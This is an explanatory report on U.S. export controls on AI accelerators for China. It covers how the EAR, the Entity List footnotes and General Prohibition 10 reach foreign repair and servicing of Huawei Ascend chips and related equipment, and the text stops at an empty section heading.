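# U.S. export controls on AI accelerators for China, and the servicing restrictions on Huawei's Ascend chips

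## How U.S. export law reaches chips made and used abroad

AI accelerators are processors that do the arithmetic for artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, much faster than ordinary computer chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the best-known ones, and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs a rival line called Ascend. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful accelerators to China, partly out of concern that they would benefit China's armed forces. In May 2025 it also warned companies worldwide that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of U.S. law, so anyone who uses or services one may commit an offence.

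U.S. law can reach a repair shop in Kuala Lumpur that takes in an Ascend server, even if the shop has no American owner, employee or supplier, because the controls apply to the chip wherever it is. Different provisions cover repairing Ascend chips or the servers that hold them, maintaining the machines that factories use to make and test Ascend chips, and repairing U.S.-designed chips, especially Nvidia's, for Chinese-owned firms, some of which run data centres outside China.

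### When a foreign item is "subject to the EAR"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Ordinary goods not on the list carry the label EAR99.

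BIS has authority over an item only if the item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* expressly warns against confusing this status with a ban or a licence requirement, and many items subject to the EAR move freely. But the status stays with an item as it travels, so BIS also has authority over later movements. Shipping the item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and changing its user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence even when no American takes part.

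All items in the United States, including those only passing through, are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as are all U.S.-origin items anywhere in the world.

A foreign-made product also becomes subject to the EAR when controlled U.S. parts make up more than a set share of its value, called the *de minimis* level. That level is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. If a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a $10,000 server with $2,000 of controlled U.S. parts, the share is 20 per cent, and BIS has no authority on this ground over its export to China. With $3,000 of such parts, BIS would have authority. Exporters do this calculation themselves.

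Some foreign-made goods get no de minimis allowance for U.S. content. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China are subject to the EAR if they contain one U.S.-origin integrated circuit of a listed type, unless an exclusion for the machine applies. BIS narrowed the allowance again in a rule effective 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a re-exporter can no longer rely on the de minimis percentages for a product containing advanced AI chips if it has reason to know that the product is for a data centre use that the rule restricts.

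BIS relies on the foreign direct product rules, rather than U.S. origin or content, to reach accelerators made in Taiwan or China. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an item made entirely outside the United States, with no American parts, falls under U.S. jurisdiction because its maker used American technology, software or American-designed equipment.

Each of these rules combines a test of how the item was made with a test of where it is going or who is involved. An item meets the manufacturing test if it is the direct product of listed U.S. technology or software, such as a circuit layout drawn with American design software. It also meets the test if it comes from a plant in which a "major component" is itself the direct product of U.S. technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single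 such tool in the plant is enough.

The advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h), matters most for AI chips. It covers chips above a performance threshold, and computers and boards containing them, wherever in the world they are bound. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS kept this worldwide rule in November 2026 but removed a separate one for AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR remains subject to it after being built into a foreign board or server.

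The same rule also covers technology for making a mask, wafer or die if a company headquartered in China developed that technology. A design file that Huawei's engineers produce in Shenzhen with American software can therefore be subject to the EAR before any factory has made a chip from it. The direct product rules would not cover a chip designed entirely with Chinese software and made and tested on tools that did not depend on U.S. technology. BIS considers it unlikely that Ascend chips were designed and made this way, but it cannot freely inspect the factories involved.

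### The Entity List and its footnotes

Other direct product rules depend on who the customer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy. Supplying a listed organisation with items subject to the EAR requires a licence, and most of the usual exemptions do not apply. But an ordinary listing covers only items already subject to the EAR, so a foreign factory could go on making chips for a listed company as long as the chips fell outside the regulations.

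In May 2020, BIS extended U.S. export law to more of the foreign-made items supplied to Huawei. *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) created a "footnote 1" designation for Entity List entries, which BIS applied to Huawei and its listed affiliates abroad. A foreign-made item is now subject to the EAR if it is made using listed U.S. technology, software or equipment and its supplier knows either that a footnote 1 company is a party to the deal or that the item will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders. The item does not have to be advanced or on the control list, and the rule covers both finished and unfinished wafers.

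Footnote 4 works in the same way for other listed organisations, with a slightly longer list of U.S. inputs that includes encryption software and technology. Footnote 5, which BIS added in December 2024, covers foreign-made chipmaking equipment. A machine can qualify merely by containing a chip made on equipment that uses U.S. technology. BIS tells suppliers to treat this possibility as a warning sign with any such machine, and Mondaq concluded that the new rules touched virtually all chipmaking equipment in the world. By April 2026 the footnote 5 rule applied to named companies and to any firm at a site in China that produces advanced logic or memory chips. A companion rule, § 734.9(k), covers a shorter list of especially sensitive machines going anywhere in China.

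The Entity List restricts companies by name, but companies can change names and owners. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, which Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying from U.S. suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to address the ownership problem by extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. Their stakes would be added together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent would be enough. BIS then suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions on Huawei do not automatically apply to its legally separate, unlisted subsidiaries.

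### Which chips count: ECCN 3A090 and total processing performance

ECCN 3A090 is the control-list category for advanced AI chips. When BIS introduced it in October 2022, one of the tests was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia responded by cutting that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second on versions for China and continued selling there. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with two simpler paragraphs. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful data centre chips, and paragraph .b covers less powerful ones that are still useful for training large AI systems. A later paragraph, .c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator.

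The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers, commonly 8 or 16 bits. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. In practice, an exporter can multiply the data sheet's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS), by the number of bits.

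The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. It is meant to catch small chips whose total performance is modest but high for their size, because a buyer could combine many of them.

| Paragraph | A chip falls within it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more |
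| 3A090.b | TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density is from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

These numbers date from the 2023 rule. Holland & Knight's list of the significant changes of November 2026 includes tougher presumptions for foundries and packaging firms about whose chips fall under paragraph .a, but no change to the numbers.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as 3A090 chips but gives no performance figures for them, so their TPP has to be calculated from figures circulated by Huawei and outside analysts. A commonly cited speed for the 910B is 320 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 320 by 16 gives a TPP of 5,120, about 7 per cent over the threshold for paragraph .a. The 910C puts two dies in one package, and Huawei engineers have given its speed as 752 TFLOPS,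 which gives a TPP of 12,032, two and a half times the threshold.

The 910B only narrowly exceeds the TPP threshold of 4,800, and Huawei sells the chip in several versions. A slower version running at 280 TFLOPS would have a TPP of 4,480. It would still fall within paragraph .a on density unless its logic die measured more than about 757 square millimetres, which is close to the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print. If the die were that large, paragraph .b would apply. No plausible version of the 910B therefore falls outside 3A090, and the 910C is far above the threshold.

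### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

Whether an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, user and intended use. A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a specific transaction. Applicants for licences covering advanced AI chips must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract and report the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP). BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the number on the order.

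A licence exception lets an exporter that meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. The conditions can be demanding. Under License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, which covers certain chips not meant for data centres, an exporter to China had to notify BIS, wait 25 days for clearance and hold a written purchase order, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). The November 2026 rule deleted two exceptions that had applied to AI chips, one for companies in favoured countries and one for small amounts of computing power.

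BIS also publishes the policy it will use to review licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) describes an Entity List entry with this policy as an effective export ban in most cases. Under case-by-case review, BIS has no presumption either way. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but they now had more reason to apply.

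### What counts as knowledge

Many of these provisions apply only if a company has "knowledge" of something, which BIS defines to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. BIS quoted this definition in a notice as early as 2004. Investigators may infer such awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, the U.S. law against bribing foreign officials uses identical concepts, and export enforcement will probably follow the decades of "high probability" cases under that law.

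In daily business, firms apply the definition by following BIS's instruction to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper user, use or destination. The November 2026 rule makes this duty more specific for data centres. On Holland & Knight's reading, an exporter that cannot get enough information about a centre's customers is now presumed to have known of the restricted use.

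Under the footnote rules, a company's knowledge helps determine whether BIS has authority over an item, as well as whether the company is to blame. A foundry in Taiwan might make a low-performance chip for an apparently independent customer that is secretly buying for Huawei. If the foundry had no reason to suspect this, the footnote 1 test is not met, and the chip is not subject to the EAR unless another rule applies. The Congressional Research Service counts this knowledge standard among the system's weaknesses because it limits firms' liability for where their exports end up. If the chip is above the 3A090 threshold, the foundry's ignorance of the real buyer does not prevent jurisdiction, since the advanced computing rule requires only knowledge that the chip is going somewhere in the world.

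The wording also lets BIS make it much harder for anyone who reads its public notices to claim ignorance, by stating in them that a violation is highly probable. The May 2025 guidance on Ascend uses that phrase.

### How a law about items reaches a service

The EAR mostly regulate items such as chips, machines, software and technical information. BIS has only a few ways to regulate an activity such as a repair.

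U.S. export law reaches foreign repairers most directly through the item being repaired. General Prohibition 10, in § 736.2(b)(10), applies to any item subject to the EAR when a person knows that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. That person may not sell, finance, store or use the item, "or otherwise service" it. The prohibition does not distinguish between American and foreign repairers, and BIS states that complying with a foreign country's rules does not relieve anyone of the EAR. The text of the prohibition did not change in November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended ten parts of the regulations but not Part 736.

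Service work also tends to involve supplying items that may themselves be subject to the EAR, such as a replacement board, a firmware file or a repair manual. Sending such an item to the customer is then an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague has "released" it, which can also count. BIS treats a software key that renews the right to use a machine like the machine itself, so if a customer is added to the Entity List after buying the hardware, later renewals fall under the new licence requirement. In one case the regulations explicitly cover repair, by making foreign-made items that meet the direct product test subject to the EAR when the supplier knows they are for the maintenance, repair or refurbishing of a supercomputer in China.

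The remaining way U.S. export law applies abroad is through the person doing the work. BIS claims authority over certain activities of "U.S. persons", broadly American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they are. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) used this authority to require a licence when U.S. persons support the development or production of certain chips in China, even if they supply no American goods. An American engineer at a foreign toolmaker can therefore need a licence to work on a machine in China. Under the rules described here, a Japanese colleague could make the same visit without one if they brought no part, software or manual subject to the EAR and no violation was connected with the machine.

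The relevant control for U.S.-designed chips held by Chinese-owned companies is § 744.23(a)(3). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates it to 17 November 2023. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which include China. The rule applies wherever the company itself is located, so it covers a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia. It regulates the movement of chips and does not mention repair labour. A workshop that ships a replacement accelerator across a border for such a firm is re-exporting it. A workshop that repairs a chip and returns it to the same user in the same country seems, on the definitions alone, to have made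 neither a re-export nor an in-country transfer. General Prohibition 10 would still apply if the workshop knew that the chip had arrived there unlawfully.

| What is serviced | Main provision | What brings the work within it |
|---|---|---|
| An Ascend chip, or a server that contains one | General Prohibition 10, § 736.2(b)(10) | The item is subject to the EAR and the servicer knows of a connected violation; nationality is irrelevant |
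| A machine that makes or tests Ascend chips | § 744.6 for the people; the equipment rules in § 734.9(e)(3) and (k) for machines and parts | A U.S. person supports restricted chip production, or the supplier provides a machine or part subject to the EAR |
| A U.S.-designed chip held by a Chinese-owned firm | § 744.23(a)(3); also § 744.24 for data centres since 19 November 2026 | Someone exports, re-exports or transfers the chip or its replacement for that firm, or for a restricted data centre use |

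## Huawei's Entity List entry and the permits to keep servicing its equipment

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, six years before its worldwide warning about Ascend chips. Four days later it gave suppliers a limited permit, the Temporary General License, to keep maintaining Huawei networks and phones already in use. The permit lasted almost fifteen months and is the clearest example of a servicing exemption for Huawei.

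### What the listing stopped

BIS justified the listing mainly by citing a criminal case. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), prosecutors in New York had indicted Huawei on 13 counts, including supplying banking services from the United States to Iran without a licence. BIS also listed 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States because it expected Huawei would otherwise buy through them. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments makes these decisions. It can add a company by majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block Huawei's removal.

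The entry requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods such as cables and screws, which suppliers can usually send to China without one. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, and in 2019 it allowed no licence exceptions.

The effect on repairs was less obvious, and suppliers asked about it. In August 2019 BIS answered that the listing applies to a service only if it involves exporting, re-exporting or transferring an item subject to the EAR. A technician could therefore inspect a router for a listed Huawei company, or reconnect its cables, without a licence, but would need one to supply U.S. parts, software updates or non-public technology, so BIS told service firms to check each job.

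The listing does not restrict imports, so a U.S. phone company could still buy a spare circuit board from Huawei. But it did restrict sending a faulty board back to Huawei in China for repair, because that was an export to a listed company. The board was subject to the EAR because it was in the United States, even though Huawei had made it. The listed affiliates included several service businesses, such as Dongguan Huawei Service and Shenzhen Huawei Technical Services.

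BIS also reminded service firms that other parts of the EAR still applied to them, including General Prohibition 10, which BIS later invoked against Ascend chips.

### The Temporary General License, clause by clause

BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) took effect on 20 May 2019 and partly restored the rules that had applied to Huawei before the listing. Suppliers could again send Huawei items that had not needed a licence on 15 May, but only for four activities. Items that needed a licence for China on other grounds still required one. The permit did not cover dealings with Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

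BIS revised the terms in August 2019 and ended most of them a year later.

| Activity | Terms in May 2019 | Changes in August 2019 | Position after August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining existing networks | Support, updates and patches under contracts signed by 16 May 2019 | No new functions; exclusions for unrelated equipment | Ended |
| Supporting consumer devices | Support, updates and patches for handsets on sale by 16 May 2019 | Extended to tablets, watches, home routers and similar devices; no new functions | Ended |
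| Security research | Telling Huawei about vulnerabilities in its equipment | None of substance | Kept permanently |
| Developing 5G standards | Working with Huawei in recognised standards bodies | Clause removed | Covered by a separate rule |

The network clause was the main maintenance exemption. It applied only if Huawei had signed a binding contract with a third party, such as a telecommunications operator, by 16 May 2019. The network also had to be "fully operational", which BIS defined as already providing services to that operator's customers. A supplier could help Huawei fix a bug or close a security hole in such a network. It could not support general-purpose computers outside the network or send equipment for other business purposes. BIS gave chipmaking machines as an example of excluded equipment.

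Under these terms, the licence would have done little for AI accelerators, because Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, after the contract deadline, and a server that a company uses for its own AI work is not a telecommunications network with customers.

The consumer clause at first covered only "handsets", which BIS had not defined. In August BIS replaced the word with phones and other personally owned devices, and added equipment such as set-top boxes and home network switches. The clause covered only models that Huawei released on or before 16 May 2019, but the purchase date didn't matter, so a customer who bought a 2018 phone in 2020 could still receive a patch containing U.S. software.

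BIS dropped the clause on 5G standards because it thought existing rules were enough, but companies remained unsure what they could discuss with Huawei engineers. In June 2020 BIS acknowledged that it was still receiving inquiries and issued a rule to address them. Suppliers may now release technology to Huawei for work on a standard without a licence if the technology is EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

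### Certificates and records

At first a supplier using the licence wrote its own statement explaining how the transaction qualified, and kept it on file. In August 2019 BIS made the supplier obtain a signed statement from the Huawei company receiving the items, before anything was sent. An email was enough, but the signatory needed authority to bind the company. The statement had to contain:

- the company's name, physical addresses and contact details, for which a post office box was not sufficient;
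- every item, with its control classification and, for physical shipments, the quantity;
- the exact clause of the licence that covered the end use, since a general declaration would not do;
- a promise to keep records and show them to U.S. officials on request.

For network maintenance, the supplier also needed documents proving that Huawei had signed the customer contract by the deadline. It could reuse a statement for later deliveries of the same items to the same recipient if the information remained accurate and it logged each delivery. BIS estimated that the change would add 787 hours of paperwork a year across all users, which suggests that it did not expect many statements.

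The new procedure gave investigators Huawei's written commitment to a particular use, but no independent evidence of that use except the contract in network cases. A supplier that ignored signs that a statement was false could still have had "knowledge" of a violation.

### Extensions, and what survived

The licence originally ran for 90 days. BIS extended it five times, to 18 November 2019 and then to 16 February, 1 April, 15 May and 13 August 2020. The short extensions made planning difficult for operators, who did not know whether they would be able to patch their networks a few months later.

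In March 2020 BIS asked the public whether to continue the licence for servicing Huawei equipment. It received 25 comments, summarised in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). All 13 from companies and trade associations supported the licence, and many wanted BIS to make it permanent or extend it by 3 to 18 months. The other 12, from individuals and anonymous writers, were strongly critical and wanted it ended immediately.

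The companies' best evidence concerned rural U.S. carriers, as many as a quarter of which had Huawei equipment, according to some commenters. Congress had authorised $1 billion to help such carriers remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, but the work was technically difficult. Several commenters also warned that unpatched phones and networks would be easier to attack, harming American users as well as Huawei's.

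BIS accepted the security argument only in part. It let the licence expire and removed it from the regulations on 17 August 2020, saying it had been meant to give users time to find other suppliers. BIS kept the clause on security research as a permanent exemption in footnote 2 to the Entity List, which is separate from the footnotes that extend the foreign direct product rules. The exemption lets a researcher tell Huawei about a flaw in an operating network. But the clauses that expressly covered patches for networks and consumer devices ended, so a U.S. software company generally needs a licence to send Huawei the fix if the fix is subject to the EAR. Companies that had used the expired licence still had to keep their certificates and logs.

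### The 2020 rule and TSMC

Huawei continued to obtain advanced chips made abroad after the 2019 listing. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, manufactured processors designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, including the Ascend 910. Under the rules at the time, chips made in Taiwan with little controlled U.S. content were not subject to the EAR, so TSMC kept delivering them.

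The footnote 1 rule, which BIS put into effect on 15 May 2020, stopped Huawei from having its chips made by TSMC. The rule covered these chips because HiSilicon designed them with American software and TSMC made them with American equipment. TSMC would have needed licences to supply them, which BIS was likely to refuse. In July 2020 TSMC said it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship to it after 14 September, when the transition period for chips already in production ended.

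TSMC could not easily have avoided the rule by reorganising its factories, because a single tool based on U.S. technology brought a plant's output under it. BIS also refused an industry request to exempt older manufacturing processes, such as 28, 65 and 130 nanometres, and a request to extend the transition by two months.

The May rule applied only if Huawei had a part in designing or producing the item. Huawei could try to avoid it by buying a standard chip designed by another company, as commenters told BIS. In August 2020 BIS removed the design condition, so the rule now applies whoever designed the chip. Newly covered chips could ship without a licence only until 14 September, and only if production had begun before 17 August.

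The rule also covers parts that will be "incorporated into" Huawei equipment, and BIS did not discuss how this affects repairs. Read literally, the rule requires a licence to supply a foreign-made memory chip for the repair of a Huawei server if the chip meets the manufacturing test, even if the server belongs to a Malaysian bank and Huawei takes no part in the work. A repair that needs parts can therefore fall under the controls even where the labour alone would not.

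The rule ended TSMC's open business with Huawei, although dies made by TSMC later reached Ascend chips through another customer.

### Individual licences and their revocation

Suppliers could still apply for licences to deal with Huawei. BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to documents that Congress released in October 2021. It approved 69 per cent of requests in that period. The $61 billion is the most that licence holders could sell, so actual sales may have been much lower.

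That approval rate is unusually high for a presumption of denial, probably in part because of a note BIS added in August 2020. Under the note, BIS would review licence applications case by case for foreign-made items that could support telecommunications equipment and devices only below the 5G level. Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, received a licence to sell Huawei 4G chips that autumn. Intel had a licence to sell it laptop processors.

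These licences became harder to defend politically as Huawei recovered. In April 2024 it released a laptop with a new Intel processor marketed for AI tasks, and Republican members of Congress objected. The Commerce Department confirmed in May that it had revoked some licences, and Intel and Qualcomm each disclosed that it had lost its own. Reuters reported in July that the department had revoked eight licences so far that year.

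If the U.S. government revokes a supplier's licence, the supplier needs a new one to send Huawei a replacement for a faulty chip, even if it sold the original lawfully. Individual licences are a weaker basis for long-term support than the 2019 permit was while it lasted, because the government can withdraw them company by company without publishing its reasons.

### Affiliates that BIS has not named

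BIS has tried to stop Huawei from buying through its affiliates by adding more of them to the Entity List. It added 46 in August 2019 and another 38 a year later, bringing the total to 152 besides Huawei itself. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) announced the 38 alongside the wider direct product rule. Most of them were branches of Huawei's cloud computing business or its OpenLab development centres.

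The August 2020 notice named Huawei companies in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam but none in Malaysia, where Huawei also operates. An American firm could sell ordinary tools or spare parts to an unlisted Malaysian subsidiary without an Entity List licence if no listed company was a party to the deal. The gap is narrower for foreign-made parts, because the footnote 1 rule depends on what the part goes into as well as who buys it.

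The 50 per cent rule, or affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, would close most of the remaining gap. It would cover a wholly owned Huawei subsidiary without a separate entry, so the subsidiary's suppliers would need licences even for EAR99 spare parts. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing listed companies from getting round the controls through affiliates that BIS had not identified.

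The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. After talks that produced a trade agreement at Busan, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that the United States agreed to this in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. BIS thus temporarily gave up a measure against evasion to obtain a concession unrelated to Huawei.

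The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. In September the two governments extended their agreement to 10 January 2027, but that did not by itself change the U.S. regulations. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS had still published nothing on 28 October. BIS filed the extension on 5 November and published it on the last day of the original suspension.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date of the suspension to 10 January 2027 and changed nothing else. BIS left the public comments on the original rule for later rulemaking.

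The law firm Crowell & Moring tells exporters that, during the suspension, they still have an affirmative duty under Red Flag 29, a warning sign about customers with listed owners that the affiliates rule introduced. But BIS's notice suspended the rule's changes to Part 732 of the regulations, where BIS publishes its red flags, so that duty is probably suspended too. The general duty to investigate suspicious customers predates the affiliates rule and still applies. Unless BIS acts again, suppliers to unlisted companies in which Huawei holds half or more will need licences once the suspension ends on 10 January 2027.

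## The May 2025 warning against using or servicing Ascend chips

Huawei's Entity List entry does not restrict buying from Huawei, so a company in Bangkok or Dubai that bought an Ascend server in 2024 had little reason to think about U.S. law. On 13 May 2025, BIS published three pages of guidance warning that anyone, in any country, who used or serviced an advanced Chinese AI chip risked violating the EAR.

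BIS applied General Prohibition 10 (GP10), the existing ban on dealing in items connected with an export violation, to a whole class of chips without amending the regulations. On the same day it dropped the AI Diffusion rule, a Biden administration plan that would have limited many countries' access to U.S. AI chips. The two announcements made Nvidia's chips easier for foreign buyers to obtain and Huawei's chips riskier for them.

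### From the design files to the repair bench

In the guidance BIS offers no evidence about any individual chip. It reasons from how companies generally design and make advanced chips:

1. The chip meets the 3A090 thresholds, and a company based in China, or with a parent company there, designed it.
2. The chip is therefore probably subject to the EAR, wherever the factory is. Its designers probably used American software, or the factory used equipment derived from U.S. technology, or both.
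3. Somebody therefore probably needed a licence during production. The designer would have needed one to send the design files to the factory, and the factory to send the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller. The involvement of a company with a footnote 1 or 4 designation, such as Huawei, would also have required one.
4. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably violated the EAR in designing or making the chip.
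5. A person who is aware of that high probability has "knowledge" of a violation. GP10 then forbids that person to buy, use, store, finance, transport or service the chip without permission from BIS.

BIS issues the licences, so it knows whether it granted any and could settle the fourth step itself. Instead it told companies to ask their suppliers, perhaps because U.S. law generally keeps licence applications confidential. BIS almost certainly granted none, since it reviews applications to supply Huawei under a presumption of denial and no licence for making Ascend chips has become public.

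The argument does not depend on which factory made the chip, although evidence that TSMC made some of the dies strengthens it for chips that contain them.

Penalties can include imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges, which cuts a violator off from items subject to the EAR. Losing export privileges is probably the most serious threat to a foreign repair firm with no American assets, because the firm may depend on American parts and software for its other work.

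### Listed and unlisted models

BIS describes its list of the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as illustrative and promises to update it as needed. BIS applied its presumption to the 910D before Huawei had released the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*.

The presumption covers any chip that meets 3A090 and comes from a company headquartered in, or with a parent headquartered in, Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, whether or not the guidance names the chip. Huawei has announced a speed of about 1,000 TFLOPS on 8-bit numbers for its newer Ascend 950 series, which gives a TPP of 8,000, well above the threshold of 4,800. The 950 is therefore in the same legal position as the 910C, but buyers have to work out its classification themselves because the guidance names only the older chip. The presumption also covers chips from Huawei's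 Chinese competitors, such as Biren and Moore Threads, if those chips are fast enough.

Huawei's small Ascend 310 processors, which it sells for devices such as cameras, fall far below the 3A090 thresholds, and the presumption does not cover them. GP10 could still apply if a repairer knew of an actual violation involving one of these chips, but BIS has not said that such a violation is likely.

The original Ascend 910 is a harder case. Tom's Hardware reported that it remains free to use because Huawei bought it lawfully from TSMC in 2019 and 2020. The chip probably meets 3A090, since its 256 TFLOPS gives a TPP of 4,096 and its logic die is small enough to put its performance density over the limit. But the reasoning in steps 3 and 4 does not hold for chips that TSMC delivered before the footnote 1 rule took full effect in September 2020. Someone servicing an original 910 would want proof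 of when TSMC delivered the die, which the owner of a second-hand server is unlikely to have. A later unlawful shipment of the same chip could also make GP10 apply.

### What a repair firm would have to confirm

Suppose a hospital group in Thailand asks a Bangkok workshop to fix a server in which one of eight Ascend 910B chips has failed. The workshop has no American staff, and the group already owns a replacement chip.

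The workshop can identify the chip from its label and find it on BIS's list. Before doing any work, it should then confirm with its supplier that BIS authorised two separate movements:

- the transfer of the production technology for the 910B from its designer to the factory that made it;
- the transfer of the chip itself from the factory to the designer or another supplier.

The workshop's "supplier" is the hospital, which may have dealt only with a local reseller. Only Huawei and the factory are likely to know about the licences. A customs receipt showing that the server entered Thailand lawfully would not help, because BIS is asking about events before the server existed. A general assurance that Huawei obeys export law would not help much either, because it would not identify a licence. The same two questions apply to the replacement chip.

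If the hospital cannot provide confirmation, the workshop would be taking a serious risk by doing the repair. Refusing the repair after the server has arrived may also cause difficulty, because GP10 covers storing, transporting and forwarding an item. Read literally, it would require the workshop to get permission to keep the server or send it back. The guidance does not address this situation. A cautious workshop would ask for the chip's model number before accepting a delivery.

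Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that none of the licence exceptions for advanced chips applies, because the restriction comes from GP10 and requires a separate waiver. A licence exception does not cure an earlier violation by someone else, and GP10 expressly rules out using these exceptions.

The Bangkok workshop could ask BIS for a waiver, but the procedure was not designed for cases like this. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that it is normally used by a company that discovers it has exported something unlawfully, reports itself and asks the Office of Export Enforcement for permission to go on dealing with the item. The workshop would instead be asking to maintain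 equipment that Huawei and its factory had allegedly made in violation of the rules. BIS gives no criteria in the guidance for granting such a request.

### How much work counts as servicing

Repairing the chip itself is the clearest case, and Crowell & Moring list repair among the prohibited activities. But according to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials answering questions from industry groups said they would regard most activities connected with one of these chips as raising a GP10 issue.

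| Work | BIS's position | How well the text supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing or replacing an Ascend chip | GP10 applies | Well: GP10 expressly covers servicing |
| Updating software that supports the use of the chip | Officials treat it as servicing the chip | Arguably: the update keeps the chip useful, but the supplier may never handle it |
| Selling a part to a company that will build it into an Ascend server | Officials say the seller risks enforcement | Poorly: the seller neither uses nor services the chip |
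| Testing one chip to learn its capabilities | BIS will not take enforcement action | The guidance states this in writing |

Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for the broader positions unclear, since a company that sells a power supply to a server maker has nothing to do with the chip that was allegedly made unlawfully. He asked BIS to publish its interpretation and the reasoning behind it, because spoken answers at industry meetings leave other companies guessing.

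A workshop that installs the power supply is in a weaker position than the company that sold it, because the workshop is working on the server, and BIS's guidance includes boards, servers and assemblies among the items that GP10 can cover. The workshop could argue that the server is a separate item from the chip, and that any violation concerned only the chip. BIS would probably reply that a server exists to run its processors, so repairing the server is a way of servicing them.

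The risk extends beyond technicians. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists data centres, cloud providers, software developers, logistics companies, banks and academic institutions among those the guidance could affect. A data centre that rents space to the owner of an Ascend server is arguably storing the chips. The EAR also forbids negotiations to facilitate prohibited activities, so a maintenance company could violate the rules by bidding for a contract, before doing any work.

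### The allowance for technical analysis

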